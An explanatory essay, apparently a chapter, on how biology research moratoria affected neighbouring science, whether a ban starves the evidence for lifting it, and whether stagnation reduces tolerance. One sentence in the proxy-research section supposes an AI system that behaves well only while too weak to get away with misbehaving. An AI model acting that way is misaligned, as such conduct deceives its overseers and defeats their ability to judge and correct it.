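If people stopped inventing tools altogether, they might notice the loss fairly soon. Krauss finds that the average gap between a new tool and the major discovery it made possible fell from 30 years in the 1800s to six years most recently. Scientists seem to be getting to a tool's most spectacular results faster than they used to, but they don't exhaust the tool that quickly. Biologists are still finding new things with light microscopes, four centuries after the first ones were built.

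## What research moratoria in biology did to the surrounding science

A moratorium is an agreed or imposed halt to a line of research, usually meant to be temporary. Since 1974, scientists and governments have halted or restricted several lines of biological research, which provides some evidence of how a ban affects neighbouring science. Most of these restrictions were much milder than anything a guardian would enforce. Some were voluntary, others only cut off government money, and the two backed by criminal penalties still allowed licensed research.

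### Recombinant DNA, 1974 to 1975

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms and copy the result inside bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford planned to do this with DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, using a relative of a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Colleagues worried that the altered bacterium might escape and spread cancer, so Berg put the experiment off.

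In July 1974 Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance. The other would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, to DNA that can copy itself in bacteria. For experiments with other animal DNA, they asked only for caution. The request could not be enforced, but as far as anyone knows, nobody ignored it.

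The pause lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 scientists met at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, and replaced the pause with graded precautions. Experiments that seemed riskier required better-sealed laboratories and bacteria less able to survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, turned this scheme into guidelines in 1976, then loosened them in stages as evidence came in. In 1979, for example, scientists working under maximum containment put the DNA of a mouse tumour virus into bacteria, and found that mice exposed to the bacteria almost never became infected. By the early 1980s most recombinant experiments were exempt.

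The seven-month pause was too short to have a clear effect on the number of papers, and nobody seems to have compared the field with a similar one that did not pause. The rules that followed probably mattered more. In 1978 a Harvard group that wanted to copy the human insulin gene had to fly to Porton Down, a military laboratory in England, for strong enough containment. The experiment failed because rat DNA had contaminated their material. Their rivals at a Californian hospital and the new company Genentech built the gene chemically, which the rules restricted far less, and got bacteria to make human insulin that year. The product was on sale by the early 1980s.

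The restriction caused some scientists a good deal of trouble, but the field grew rapidly. The guidelines have lasted much longer than the pause did. NIH did not propose a full replacement for them until August 2026, in its *Request for Comment* (2026). The replacement would cover all biohazards while removing red tape for low-risk research.

### Embryonic stem cells, 2001 to 2009

Embryonic stem cells can turn into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 James Thomson's team in Wisconsin first isolated human ones, which then required destroying embryos. In August 2001 President George W. Bush allowed federal money for research on existing cell lines (populations of cells that keep dividing in the laboratory), but not for creating or studying new ones. Private and state money could still pay for anything that state law allowed.

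The boundary was therefore a date, which made it precise but still awkward in practice. Most of the approved lines were contaminated with mouse cells, so they were little use for therapy. A scientist with federal funding who also wanted to study new lines needed a physically separate laboratory, with its own staff and equipment. Fred Gage of the Salk Institute, quoted in The Scientist's *Bush and Science at Loggerheads*, said, "I'm limiting my effort in this field," because it took so much time and money away from other work.

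Furman, Murray and Stern (2012), in *Growing Stem Cells*, measured the effect by counting later papers that cited 16 important papers on human embryonic stem cells, which NIH had listed just before the policy. They counted citing papers by American authors separately from the rest. The American share could fall simply because science was growing in other countries, so they did the same for RNA interference, a way of switching off individual genes. That field also took off in 1998 and had American pioneers, but it faced no new restriction.

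Suppose Americans wrote 50 of every 100 follow-on papers in both stem cells and RNA interference before the policy. Afterwards they still write 50 in RNA interference, the control field, but only 38 in stem cells. The ratio of American to foreign stem-cell papers has then fallen from 1 to 38/62, or about 0.61, a drop of 39 per cent relative to the control field.

Those figures are invented, but the real result is about the same size. American follow-on research was 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level. The shortfall was 59 per cent in 2002 and 2003 and 29 per cent from 2004 to 2007, and by 2007 it was no longer statistically detectable.

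Scientists found ways around the restriction. Harvard set up a stem cell institute in 2004 and had attracted about $50 million from donors by 2006. The top 25 American universities recovered almost completely, while other institutions recovered only partly. Papers Americans wrote with foreign colleagues dipped in 2001 and then held up, while papers with only American authors fell much further. State funding came too late to explain the start of the recovery, since the first state to pay for research projects, New Jersey, did so in December 2005.

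The estimate of 35 to 40 per cent depends on the choice of control field. When Furman and colleagues compared human embryonic stem cells with other stem-cell research, such as work on adult or animal cells, American embryonic work clearly fell behind only in 2002 and 2003. They consider this a poor control because scientists could easily switch between the two. But if Americans had moved into the unrestricted work, that work should have grown and made the gap look larger. The smaller gap suggests that American research on other stem cells lost ground too. The data don't show whether the restriction also discouraged permitted work in related areas or American stem-cell research was slipping for some other reason, in which case the estimate is too high.

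The most important substitute came from Japan, where Shinya Yamanaka's group turned ordinary mouse cells into something very like embryonic stem cells in 2006. His group and Thomson's did the same with human cells in 2007. This removed much of the need for embryos. But Yamanaka chose his starting list of genes largely from what scientists already knew about embryonic stem cells, so the substitute for the forbidden material depended on earlier work with similar material.

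President Barack Obama lifted the restriction in March 2009. In early 2026, however, NIH paused new submissions to its registry of embryonic stem cell lines, according to *Recent NIH Policy Actions of Interest* (Seger, 2026).

### Gain-of-function research, 2014 to 2017 and since 2025

Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe new or stronger abilities, such as spreading more easily. The argument over them became public in 2011, when Dutch and American teams made versions of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. Flu researchers voluntarily paused this work for about a year. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for experiments that might make influenza or the SARS and MERS coronaviruses more dangerous in mammals. It also asked scientists already doing such work to stop.

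This pause lasted a little over three years and ended in December 2017, when the government began reviewing such projects case by case. It initially stopped 21 projects, ten of which NIH later exempted. Some of the affected scientists were adapting MERS to mice, because ordinary mice don't catch it and drugs and vaccines are hard to test without sick mice. Adapting a virus to a new host is a gain of function, so the rule, which covered MERS by name, also applied to work on protecting people from it. Nobody seems to have measured the effect on the wider field the way Furman and colleagues did for stem cells.

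President Donald Trump's executive order of May 2025 went further. NIH stopped accepting applications for "dangerous" gain-of-function research, and in July 2025 it suspended 40 projects. Even critics of gain-of-function research objected to the list because it included work on bacteria and fungi that posed very little risk to the public (Reason, 2025). About half of the suspended projects concern tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic.

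In July 2026, the U.S. government followed with a permanent policy, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026). It bans federal funding for research that could seriously harm society and that either aims at any of seven outcomes or has a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making a microbe spread more easily, making it resistant to treatment, changing which hosts it infects and recreating an extinct microbe. Earlier American rules applied to a list of named pathogens, but this policy covers any microbe that can harm people, animals, plants or materials.

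The second outcome helps to explain why tuberculosis researchers are in trouble. A standard way to find out how a drug works is to grow bacteria that resist it and see what has changed. That breaks the rule if it could cause "significant negative societal consequences", which scientists must judge before they apply for money. If they think a project might produce one of the seven outcomes, it goes to a new independent review body. If a project unexpectedly proves dangerous, they must stop and report it within 24 hours. They can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years if they fail to recognise the problem.

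Under those rules, a cautious scientist will avoid even permitted research that comes close to what is restricted. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls on such research, says the policy could turn out anywhere from "too permissive to too restrictive". Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity expert at Johns Hopkins, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research connected with infectious disease. The American Society for Microbiology (ASM, 2026) predicts that it will make the country worse at responding to outbreaks.

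Purely computational research remains eligible for funding under the policy, even if it designs new microbes, unless it involves a foreign country or institution on the government's list of concern. The White House science office must review the policy at least every four years. The policy does not yet cover privately funded research, though officials are considering how to do so.

Agencies were due to issue guidance to universities by mid-November 2026, and universities have until mid-January 2027 to set up their own review committees. The suspended projects have to wait for both. They had already been on hold for a year when the policy appeared, long enough for a laboratory to lose its staff. A related restriction extends to work that does not enhance viruses. According to SEJ's *NIH Revives Network To Study Emerging Diseases, But With New Restrictions* (2026), NIH restarted a research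 network on emerging diseases in October but barred it from looking for new viruses in wildlife, which researchers consider part of its purpose.

### Select agents since 2002

Select agents are microbes and toxins, such as anthrax and Ebola, that the US government considers possible weapons. After someone mailed anthrax spores to journalists and senators in 2001, Congress passed two laws that restricted who could handle select agents. Laboratories that work with them must now register, keep detailed inventories, control access and submit staff to background checks. Because the laws did not stop any line of research and have no end date, they are the best evidence of how permanent supervision affects work that remains legal.

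Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University, who led a study of how biosecurity laws affected research, told The Scientist (*Biosecurity laws hobble research*) that each $1 million of funding produced an average of 17 anthrax papers before 2002 and three afterwards. The cost of a paper therefore rose from about $59,000 to about $330,000. The cost of an Ebola paper rose less, perhaps twofold.

Total output still rose. More people published on anthrax and Ebola after 2002, and more institutions worked together, because the government was spending far more on defence against biological weapons. That spending also makes the cost figures hard to interpret. A sudden increase in funding pays for new buildings and inexperienced teams before it pays for results, so papers per dollar would probably have fallen even without the laws. Casman's figures therefore give an upper limit on the damage the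 rules did, and the true damage could be much lower.

Two other findings are harder to explain by money. Authors left select-agent research faster than before, which did not happen in research on *Klebsiella*, a common hospital bacterium that the team used for comparison. Americans also wrote fewer papers with foreign colleagues on anthrax work that did not require the live, virulent bacterium, although they wrote more with them on Ebola.

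*Pathogen Security* recounts a warning by Arturo Casadevall and the microbiologist David Relman that such rules might leave society more vulnerable by slowing research on countermeasures. Some of the loss may be permanent. In October 2001, before the new laws had passed, Iowa State University destroyed its collection of anthrax strains to avoid having to guard them.

### Psychedelics since the late 1960s

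The restriction of LSD, psilocybin (the active ingredient of magic mushrooms) and similar drugs is the closest case to an indefinite ban. In the 1950s and early 1960s, psychiatrists gave LSD to roughly 40,000 patients and published more than a thousand papers about it, though few of the trials would meet modern standards. After recreational use spread, the United States made possession a federal crime in 1968 and in 1970 put the drugs in Schedule I, the strictest legal category, for substances with a high potential for abuse and no accepted medical use. A 1971 United Nations treaty extended similar controls to most of the world.

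Both the American law and the treaty allowed research under licence, but few scientists applied, and even fewer found funding. The last large American programme of LSD therapy ended in the mid-1970s. After that, almost no American scientist gave a psychedelic to a volunteer until 1990, when Rick Strassman began a study of DMT in New Mexico after two years of applications. Research did not properly revive until after 2006, when a team at Johns Hopkins published a careful trial of psilocybin in healthy volunteers.

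Scheduling was probably only part of the reason LSD research declined. A 1962 American law had already required drug companies to prove that their products worked, which is difficult with LSD because patients can tell whether they have taken it. The manufacturer, Sandoz, stopped supplying the drug in the mid-1960s. The historian Matthew Oram has argued that these problems were undermining LSD therapy before the bans. But they don't explain why almost nobody tried again for fifteen years, while psychiatrists tested many other drugs under the same standards of proof.

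The effect on neighbouring science was much smaller. Pharmacologists went on using psychedelics in animals and test tubes, and in 1979 two of them used radioactively labelled LSD to help show that the brain has more than one type of receptor for serotonin, a chemical messenger. Serotonin research continued to flourish and led to new antidepressants. But clinical trials, the only research that could show whether psychedelics helped patients, disappeared. Stanislav Grof, a leading LSD therapist, turned to rapid breathing to produce similar states of mind, but this could not test whether the drugs themselves worked.

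The ban is still in place, but some countries have loosened it. For example, Australia has allowed authorised psychiatrists to prescribe psilocybin for some cases of depression since 2023. The evidence behind such changes came from a few persistent scientists, often funded by private donors, and from countries such as Switzerland, where regulators were relatively willing to grant exceptions.

Evidence about banned psychedelics also came from people who broke the law. In 2013 two researchers in Norway, Teri Krebs and Pål-Ørjan Johansen, used an American health survey to compare about 22,000 people who had taken psychedelics with 108,000 who had not. They found no sign that the users had more mental health problems. People who choose to take LSD may differ from those who don't, so this does not prove the drugs safe. But the evidence was useful, and a guardian that enforced the ban perfectly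 would have prevented anyone from collecting it.

### Mirror life since 2024

Scientists are trying to stop work on mirror life before it produces anything. In December 2024, 38 researchers wrote in *Science* that nobody should create mirror bacteria and that funders should not support attempts to do so. They thought such a cell was probably at least ten years away. Several of them had wanted to make one. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had held a US government grant to work toward one, gave up the project.

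The call had no legal force and no end date, but it began to shape policy within two years. A footnote in the July 2026 policy counts "creation of mirror organisms" as dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes it ineligible for American federal funding. According to Huxiu, no government had passed a law against mirror life by September 2026, and scientists disagreed about whether a ban was right at that stage.

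The U.S. Government policy does not mention mirror molecules, so it should not affect chemists who make mirror proteins as possible medicines. Projects that fall between a molecule and a cell are harder to judge. Ribosomes are the machines that cells use to build proteins. A mirror ribosome could produce mirror medicines cheaply, but it would also be one of the hardest parts of a mirror bacterium to make. A scientist applying for money to build a mirror ribosome would have to decide whether the project could "potentially" lead to a mirror organism and therefore needs review.

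It is too early to measure the call's effect on mirror-bacteria research by counting papers, and it will still be hard in ten years, because there was never an established field whose output could fall. The stem-cell study could trace the work that followed 16 landmark papers, but research on mirror bacteria has no such papers and never will if the call succeeds.

### Why some fields recovered

The cases differ in several ways at once, so they can't show exactly how much each difference matters.

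| Case | How long | Boundary | Could others carry on? | What happened nearby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 7 months, then safety rules | Clear | No, almost everyone paused | Field boomed |
| Embryonic stem cells | 7½ years | Clear | Yes, abroad or with private money | US work fell by over a third, then recovered |
| Gain-of-function, 2014 | 3 years | Blurred | Yes, without US money | MERS studies stopped, some exempted |
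| Gain-of-function, 2025 | No end date | Blurred | Yes, without US money | Tuberculosis projects suspended |
| Select agents | No end date | Clear | Yes, with registration or abroad | More papers, at a much higher cost |
| Psychedelics | No end date | Clear | Rarely, with a licence | Human trials nearly vanished, laboratory work went on |
| Mirror life | No end date | Clear for cells, blurred for their parts | Few want to | Too early to measure |

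The length of a moratorium matters partly because scientists' careers are limited. Berg's colleagues could do other experiments for seven months and then return to the paused work. A psychiatrist who had learned to treat patients with LSD in 1965 was near retirement by the time trials resumed, and hardly anyone had trained a successor. The stem-cell figures also show that substitutes take time to organise. American scientists needed about three years to find donors, build separate laboratories and recruit foreign partners, so a shorter restriction might have ended just when it was doing the most damage.

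Clearly defining what is restricted mainly protects research in neighbouring fields. Psychedelics were on an exact list of molecules, and serotonin research flourished. The vague definition of gain-of-function research has caught people trying to cure tuberculosis. But a clear definition does little for the forbidden subject itself, as the decades-long gap in psychedelic trials shows. The select-agent rules are a partial exception to this pattern, since foreign collaboration shrank even on anthrax work that needed no dangerous bacteria. Scientists, or their universities, apparently avoided the subject as well as the microbe.

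The effect of a restriction also depends on whether scientists accept the reason for it. Furman and colleagues expected researchers to look hardest for ways around a restriction when they disagreed with it, the field was exciting and other funding was available. All three conditions held for stem cell research. Many of the biologists who know most about mirror cells support the call not to create them, so few are likely to look for a way around it. Their support makes a ban easier to maintain, but it leaves fewer experts to notice if the danger has been exaggerated.

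Most of the recoveries depended on some scientists being free to continue. While American stem-cell scientists struggled, colleagues in Britain, Israel, Singapore and Sweden worked under more permissive rules, and Americans could join them. At least some of the missing work could therefore happen elsewhere, so the world lost less than the American figures suggest. Furman and colleagues also relied on foreign research as a baseline for judging American output. Recombinant DNA is the exception, because nearly everyone stopped together and the field still recovered. But that halt lasted only months, and the scientists who called it also decided when to end it.

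A worldwide ban on new stem cell lines in 2001 would have left Harvard's donors with nothing to fund and American scientists with no foreign laboratories to join. The data give no reason to think that the field would have recovered by 2007, or that anyone could have estimated with much confidence how far behind it was.

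## Whether a ban cuts off the evidence for lifting it

The most direct way to learn whether a mirror bacterium would infect animals is to make one and expose animals to it in a sealed laboratory, which a ban on mirror bacteria forbids. A biologist who asks a hundred years later whether the ban is still right may have little more evidence than the people who wrote it.

The passing of time under a ban provides little evidence about whether to lift it. If millions of people take a new drug for a century and it harms none of them, that is excellent evidence that the drug is safe. But if nobody has ever made mirror bacteria, a century without a mirror-bacteria disaster is almost no evidence of how dangerous they are. That record would fit both the supporters' claim that the ban was working and the opponents' claim that there had never been anything to fear.

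### Collingridge's dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology, described a similar problem in 1980. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his argument that people can control a technology in its early stages, but don't yet know enough about its harms to justify doing so. Once the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow". For example, governments began to clean up exhaust fumes only after millions of dirty cars were on the road.

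Banning a technology before anyone has built it secures control early and maintains it, but people may continue to know too little about the technology.

Collingridge advised people to prefer decisions that are easy to correct and to keep other options open. A ban does well by this standard in one respect, because people can lift a ban but can't recall an organism that is multiplying in the sea. But they will correct a mistaken ban only if they can find out it was a mistake.

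The dilemma is worse for some technologies than for others. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, people can know little about a new technology and still understand its dangers, because even a revolutionary factory emits pollutants that behave according to ordinary chemistry. Most of the big successes in controlling environmental risks over recent decades involved dangers of this kind. Control has been harder where the technology does harm in a new way, where the harm depends on how people respond, or where the technology is a vague and expanding set of abilities. A mirror bacterium would be a new organism, but biologists have long studied infection and immunity, so they can learn a good deal about its dangers without making one. Superintelligence looks hard to control for all three reasons.

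### An option nobody tries

Statisticians study a simpler version of the problem, called the multi-armed bandit after the slot machine. A gambler faces two machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull gives information only about the machine pulled. Suppose one machine pays out 80 per cent of the time and the other 50 per cent. The gambler tries each once, then always plays the one with the better record. There is a 10 per cent chance that the better machine fails on its first pull and the worse one pays. In that case, the gambler will play the worse machine forever and learn nothing more about the better one.

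Banihashem, Collina and Slivkins (2026), in *Bandit Social Learning with Exploration Episodes*, asked whether a group would escape this trap if each member made several choices in a row, which would give them a selfish reason to experiment. They found that this wasn't enough, because in every version of their main model the group had some chance of permanently giving up on the better option. They conclude that someone outside the group has to ensure that exploration happens.

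Economists have applied the same idea to AI. In the main model of Gans's *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024), people discover harms only by using the technology. Suppose, with invented numbers, that over two periods a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period, has a 40 per cent chance of also doing damage of 3 per period, and that people value the second period at 90 per cent of the first. Trying it loses 0.2 on average in the first period. But there is a 60 per cent chance that it proves harmless and people keep it, which adds 0.54 on average, so the trial is worthwhile overall. If they can't stop using it once they have started, they must expect a loss in the second period too, so they do better not to try it.

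Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, reach a more cautious conclusion. They also assume that people may be unable to undo the harm, but in their model people learn about the danger over time whether or not they use the technology, which Gans calls "lab learning". The best policy in the model is therefore to adopt slowly.

The case for waiting is much weaker if nobody is doing the laboratory work. A ban on mirror bacteria that also stopped people from studying mirror proteins and immunity would keep Acemoglu and Lensman's caution but lose much of the learning that justifies it. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans prefers small-scale experiments to a pause, as long as people can still limit the damage. That is reasonable for a product whose harm grows with the number of users, but it is poor advice about an organism if one escaped cell could be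 enough to cause the harm.

### How many indirect studies would be enough

People can learn something about a banned technology through proxy research, which is permitted work such as theory, simulation or tests of weakened versions. An invented example shows how much proxy research it might take to revise a ban.

Suppose people think a technology has a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, and would lift the ban if that chance fell to 1 per cent. The odds of catastrophe would have to fall from 1:4 to 1:99, a factor of 99/4, or 24.75. By Bayes' rule, a favourable study divides the odds by the number of times likelier its result would be if the technology were safe than if it were dangerous. If the studies are independent, these factors multiply.

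| Each favourable study divides the odds by | Studies needed |
|---|---|
| 5 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 34 |
| 1.01 | 323 |
| 1 | No number is enough |

A test that never raises a false alarm has a factor of 5 if it would catch a real danger four times in five, and a factor of 1.1 if it would catch one only one time in eleven. At a factor of exactly 1, the result would be equally likely whether or not the danger is real, so the study provides no evidence about the ban, however well the scientists carry it out.

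Mixed results make this much slower. Suppose each study can err in either direction, so that a favourable result divides the odds by 1.1 and an unfavourable one multiplies them by 1.1. People then need 34 more favourable results than unfavourable ones. Each study would be right only about 52 per cent of the time, so even if the technology is perfectly safe, reaching that lead would take about 714 studies on average.

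If all the studies share a flaw, further studies can stop lowering the estimated risk. Suppose they all rely on the same model of the immune system, and there is a 5 per cent chance that the model would make even a deadly organism look harmless. Favourable results could then lower the odds that the organism is deadly by at most a factor of 20, however many there were, and the estimate would not fall below about 1.2 per cent. To get it below 1 per cent, people would have to reduce the chance of such a flaw to about 4 per cent or find evidence that does not depend on the model.

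For a danger to all of humanity, 1 per cent is a very lax standard. If people insisted on one in a million, the odds would have to fall by a factor of about 250,000, and a single line of evidence would need less than a one-in-250,000 chance of missing a real danger. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) gives reasons to doubt that any scientific argument is that reliable. It cites an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones. In one case, a data-processing mistake showed protein molecules as their mirror images and led to the retraction of five prominent papers. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) uses a one-in-ten or one-in-a-hundred chance of error in a particle collider's safety assessment.

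Ord and colleagues point out that a risk estimate of one in a billion applies only if the argument behind it is sound. If the argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and the chance of catastrophe would then be one in a thousand, the overall risk is just over one in a million.

Independent arguments are the best remedy. If three independent lines of evidence each have a one-in-a-hundred chance of missing the danger, and none of them finds it, together they could lower the odds that it exists by up to a factor of a million. So a world under an AI guardian would gain more from a few research groups with different methods than from hundreds of studies in one tradition.

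### Two predictions about nuclear explosions

In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist on the American atomic bomb project, realised that a nuclear explosion might be hot enough to start fusion in the surrounding air or water, and that the fusion could spread around the world. Robert Oppenheimer ordered calculations, which indicated that this would not happen.

Los Alamos physicists wrote up a version of the argument in 1946. A fire spreads only if the burning part produces energy faster than it loses it, so they compared how fast nitrogen fusion would release energy with how fast hot electrons would radiate it away. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so the physicists assumed an extravagantly high rate, and they exaggerated the danger wherever else they were unsure. The losses still exceeded the gains at every temperature, although the margin became worryingly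 small at the highest ones. They admitted that their argument was complex and lacked a proper experimental basis. A more thorough calculation in 1979 also ruled out a fire in the air. By that calculation, a fire in the oceans would need a 20-million-megaton bomb to start it and a concentration of deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, twenty times that of the oceans.

In 1954 the designers of an American hydrogen bomb predicted that their test, Castle Bravo, would release about 6 megatons, and certainly between 4 and 8. It released 15. The bomb contained two forms of lithium, and the designers had assumed that only lithium-6 would contribute. According to Bostrom, lithium-7 contributed more. Fallout poisoned people on nearby islands and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died. Ord and colleagues note that the designers understood the underlying physics, but their model of the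 explosion was incomplete.

The ignition problem was easier in one way, because the physicists only had to show that a quantity stayed below a limit. They could overestimate everything that would raise it and still get a useful answer, whereas the designers of Castle Bravo needed the actual number. People trying to justify lifting a ban can often work by showing that a quantity stays below a limit too. But overestimating the reactions they include doesn't protect them against one they have wrongly dismissed.

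Both predictions were also tested with a real bomb. The first nuclear test, in July 1945, confirmed that the air would not burn, and Castle Bravo exposed the mistake about lithium. Experiments on lithium-7 could in principle have revealed that mistake without a bomb, but the designers thought the isotope didn't matter. Bostrom says we were lucky that the failed calculation was the one about Castle Bravo.

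### Other substitutes for a trial

A simulation of Castle Bravo based on its designers' assumptions would have predicted about 6 megatons every time. Simulations are good at working out the consequences of what people already believe, but even millions of them run by a guardian would do little to correct a false belief. Biologists can do better by combining simulations with measurements of the parts a ban permits, for example by testing whether immune cells react to mirror proteins, but they would still have to infer how a whole organism would behave.

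Weakened versions more closely resemble the banned technology. Researchers might learn how animals' immune systems respond to mirror cells by studying one that can live only on a nutrient found in laboratories. They would learn much less about whether a hardier cell could survive in soil, and building the weakened cell would teach them most of what they needed to build the hardier one. Weak AI systems are similarly limited as evidence about superintelligence, because a system might behave well only while it is too weak to get away with behaving badly.

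The most direct way to test a banned technology is in an isolated facility. In 1979, for example, experiments with a mouse tumour virus helped to justify looser rules on recombinant DNA. But experiments on mice in a sealed room can't show what an organism would do to an ocean over fifty years, and a leak of mirror bacteria might cause the catastrophe the ban exists to prevent. Some dangers couldn't be contained by any facility. Physicists have considered whether a particle collider could create a bubble of a different kind of vacuum, which would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything.

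Nobody can safely test whether a particle collider would destroy the Earth, so physicists looked for a natural analogue. Cosmic rays, many with more energy than any collider can produce, have struck the Moon for billions of years without destroying it. Physicists used a refined version of this argument to estimate the risk that an American collider would turn the Earth into "strange matter", an exotic substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. They put the risk below two in a billion per year. Ord and colleagues counted about 30 steps in the argument. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3 per cent, more than a million times the estimated risk.

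The reasoning had a gap, which Max Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out in 2005. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would be alive to notice. After correcting for this, they still put the risk below one in a trillion, but the collider had already been running for five years. When people later worried that the Large Hadron Collider might make black holes, physicists offered three arguments that it was safe, so that if one failed the others might still hold.

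No one has found mirror bacteria in nature, which could mean that they cannot survive there or that evolution never produced any.

### When ignorance is worth its price

In the ordinary bandit problem, a bad pull wastes one turn. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) studied learners in worlds where a mistake can be fatal. They proved that, under a mild assumption, a learner that explores enough to be sure of eventually acting as well as possible in any computable world will end up either destroyed or unable to do much. Such a learner eventually tries everything, including actions that are fatal.

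They think it can be reasonable to stop exploring even though an untried option might be better. Safer methods include learning from a trusted mentor, simulating the danger, and taking only steps that are probably reversible. Most of these are forms of proxy research, and they give up the guarantee of finding the best option.

A society that cares about the distant future has more reason to find out whether an indefinite ban is a mistake, because the harm from a mistake would continue forever, but it also has more to lose from a catastrophe. Classic proofs show that even an optimal gambler may never learn which of two slot machines is better. *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses* (2019) notes that these proofs assume later pulls matter less than earlier ones. A gambler who cares equally about every pull will eventually learn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's model,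 if a disaster would do great damage, it can be better to adopt a technology more slowly when it would improve faster, partly because the potential damage would grow too and partly because short delays matter less.

Suppose a ban blocks a treatment that would save 100,000 lives a year, and the catastrophe it is meant to prevent would kill 8 billion people. If lifting the ban carried a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe, it would lead to 1.6 billion deaths on average, as many as keeping the ban for 16,000 years. At a 1 per cent risk, the equivalent is 800 years. These numbers are invented, and they leave out future generations, whose loss would make the catastrophe far worse. On these assumptions, it seems that a century or two of ignorance could easily be worth accepting, and that even imperfect proxy research would greatly change how long people should be willing to accept it.

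One objection is that anyone could block anything by describing a large enough disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), which argues that even small chances of extreme harm deserve serious attention, replies that the probabilities people give for an AI disaster are far from tiny. Ord and colleagues consider the fear that dropping a pencil might destroy the world. Nobody knows how this could happen, so not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to be disastrous, and the two fears cancel out. Mirror bacteria are different because biologists can explain how they might evade the immune system and spread.

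A guardian could also give people time to study a risk. Bostrom imagines that the bomb scientists had found a 1 per cent chance of igniting the atmosphere and needed ten more years to settle the question. They might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. If a guardian had prevented anyone from racing ahead, they could have taken the ten years. But somebody would still have had to do the calculations, so a ban that people hope to review needs to come with funding for proxy research, including for scientists who think the ban is a mistake.

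## Economic growth, stagnation and tolerance

Even if scientists could find out how dangerous a banned technology was, people would still have to decide which risks were worth taking and whose interests counted. Some economists think people make such decisions less generously when they stop getting richer. If so, a ban that slowed the economy could hold back moral progress even if everyone remained free to think and speak.

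### Living better than before

The best-known version of this argument comes from the Harvard economist Benjamin Friedman, who published a book on it in 2005. In *Capitalism, economic growth & democracy* (2007), he argues that people judge how well off they are by comparing their lives with their own past and with the lives of those around them. He thinks doing well on one comparison partly makes up for doing badly on the other. People whose lives are improving therefore care less about staying ahead of their neighbours, and feel less threatened by immigrants, minorities or help for the poor. When their incomes stop rising, they care more about their position relative to others.

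On this account, tolerance depends on growth rather than wealth. Friedman quotes Adam Smith's observation that people get used to any permanent situation and end up about as happy in one as in another. So even a very rich country could become less tolerant if it stops growing. The same risk would remain if a guardian gave everyone a comfortable life and then kept the economy from growing.

In a 2005 Carnegie Council talk, *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth*, Benjamin Friedman said that by growth he means rising living standards for most people, not just a rising average. He also said that people compare their lives with how they lived ten or fifteen years ago, or with how their parents lived, so an ordinary recession should not matter much.

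American attitudes to immigrants are one of his main examples. Anti-immigrant violence broke out in the 1850s and largely disappeared during the industrial boom after the Civil War. Hostility returned in the long farm depression of the 1880s and 1890s, then faded after 1900, when growth resumed and Americans began "Americanizing" the newcomers. Congress passed harsh, discriminatory quotas in 1921 and 1924, after two downturns, and replaced them in 1965, during a long expansion. Britain opened its universities to people outside the Anglican Church in the 1870s and reformed race relations in the 1960s, both when the economy was doing well. In Germany, the Nazis won only 2.8 per cent of the vote in 1928, before the Great Depression.

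But in the United States, the Depression made society more open and generous. Friedman calls this a major exception, and suggests that the hardship was so severe and widespread that people felt they were all in the same position. That may be right, but it makes his theory hard to test, because hardship was also severe and widespread in Germany, where people turned to Hitler.

The US immigration quota laws are also weaker evidence that stagnation breeds intolerance than they seem. Friedman blames two short downturns after the First World War, but he also says his argument is not about business cycles. By 1924, when the second quota law passed, American incomes were well above their 1921 level.

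At the Carnegie Council, an audience member contrasted the Indian state of Gujarat, where incomes had risen quickly but hostility to Muslims was intense, with the much poorer state of Bihar, which had little religious intolerance. Friedman replied that nobody would think economics was all that mattered. He also predicted that if China kept growing at the same rate, it would begin to liberalise politically "within our lifetimes". Chinese incomes have more than tripled since then, though growth has slowed, and China is still a one-party state.

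### Fast growth or faster growth

Davis and Knauss (2013), in *The moral consequences of economic growth*, tested Friedman's idea statistically in 84 countries between 1989 and 2007, rather than arguing from historical episodes, which a writer can choose selectively. They used the World Values Survey, which asks people to place themselves on a ten-point scale between the view that people should take more responsibility for providing for themselves and the view that the government should take more responsibility for ensuring that everyone is provided for. They averaged the answers for each country and survey year, which gave them 154 figures to compare with economic growth.

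The growth rate had no statistically significant effect on support for government responsibility, but a rise in the growth rate did. When a country's growth was five percentage points above its average for the previous five years, support was almost 0.2 points higher.

This difference matters a great deal if a ban permanently cuts growth, say from 3 per cent to 0.5 per cent. If Friedman is right, people become less generous and stay that way. If only changes in growth matter, support for helping others falls at first but recovers within about five years as people get used to the lower rate, just as Smith thought they got used to a level of income.

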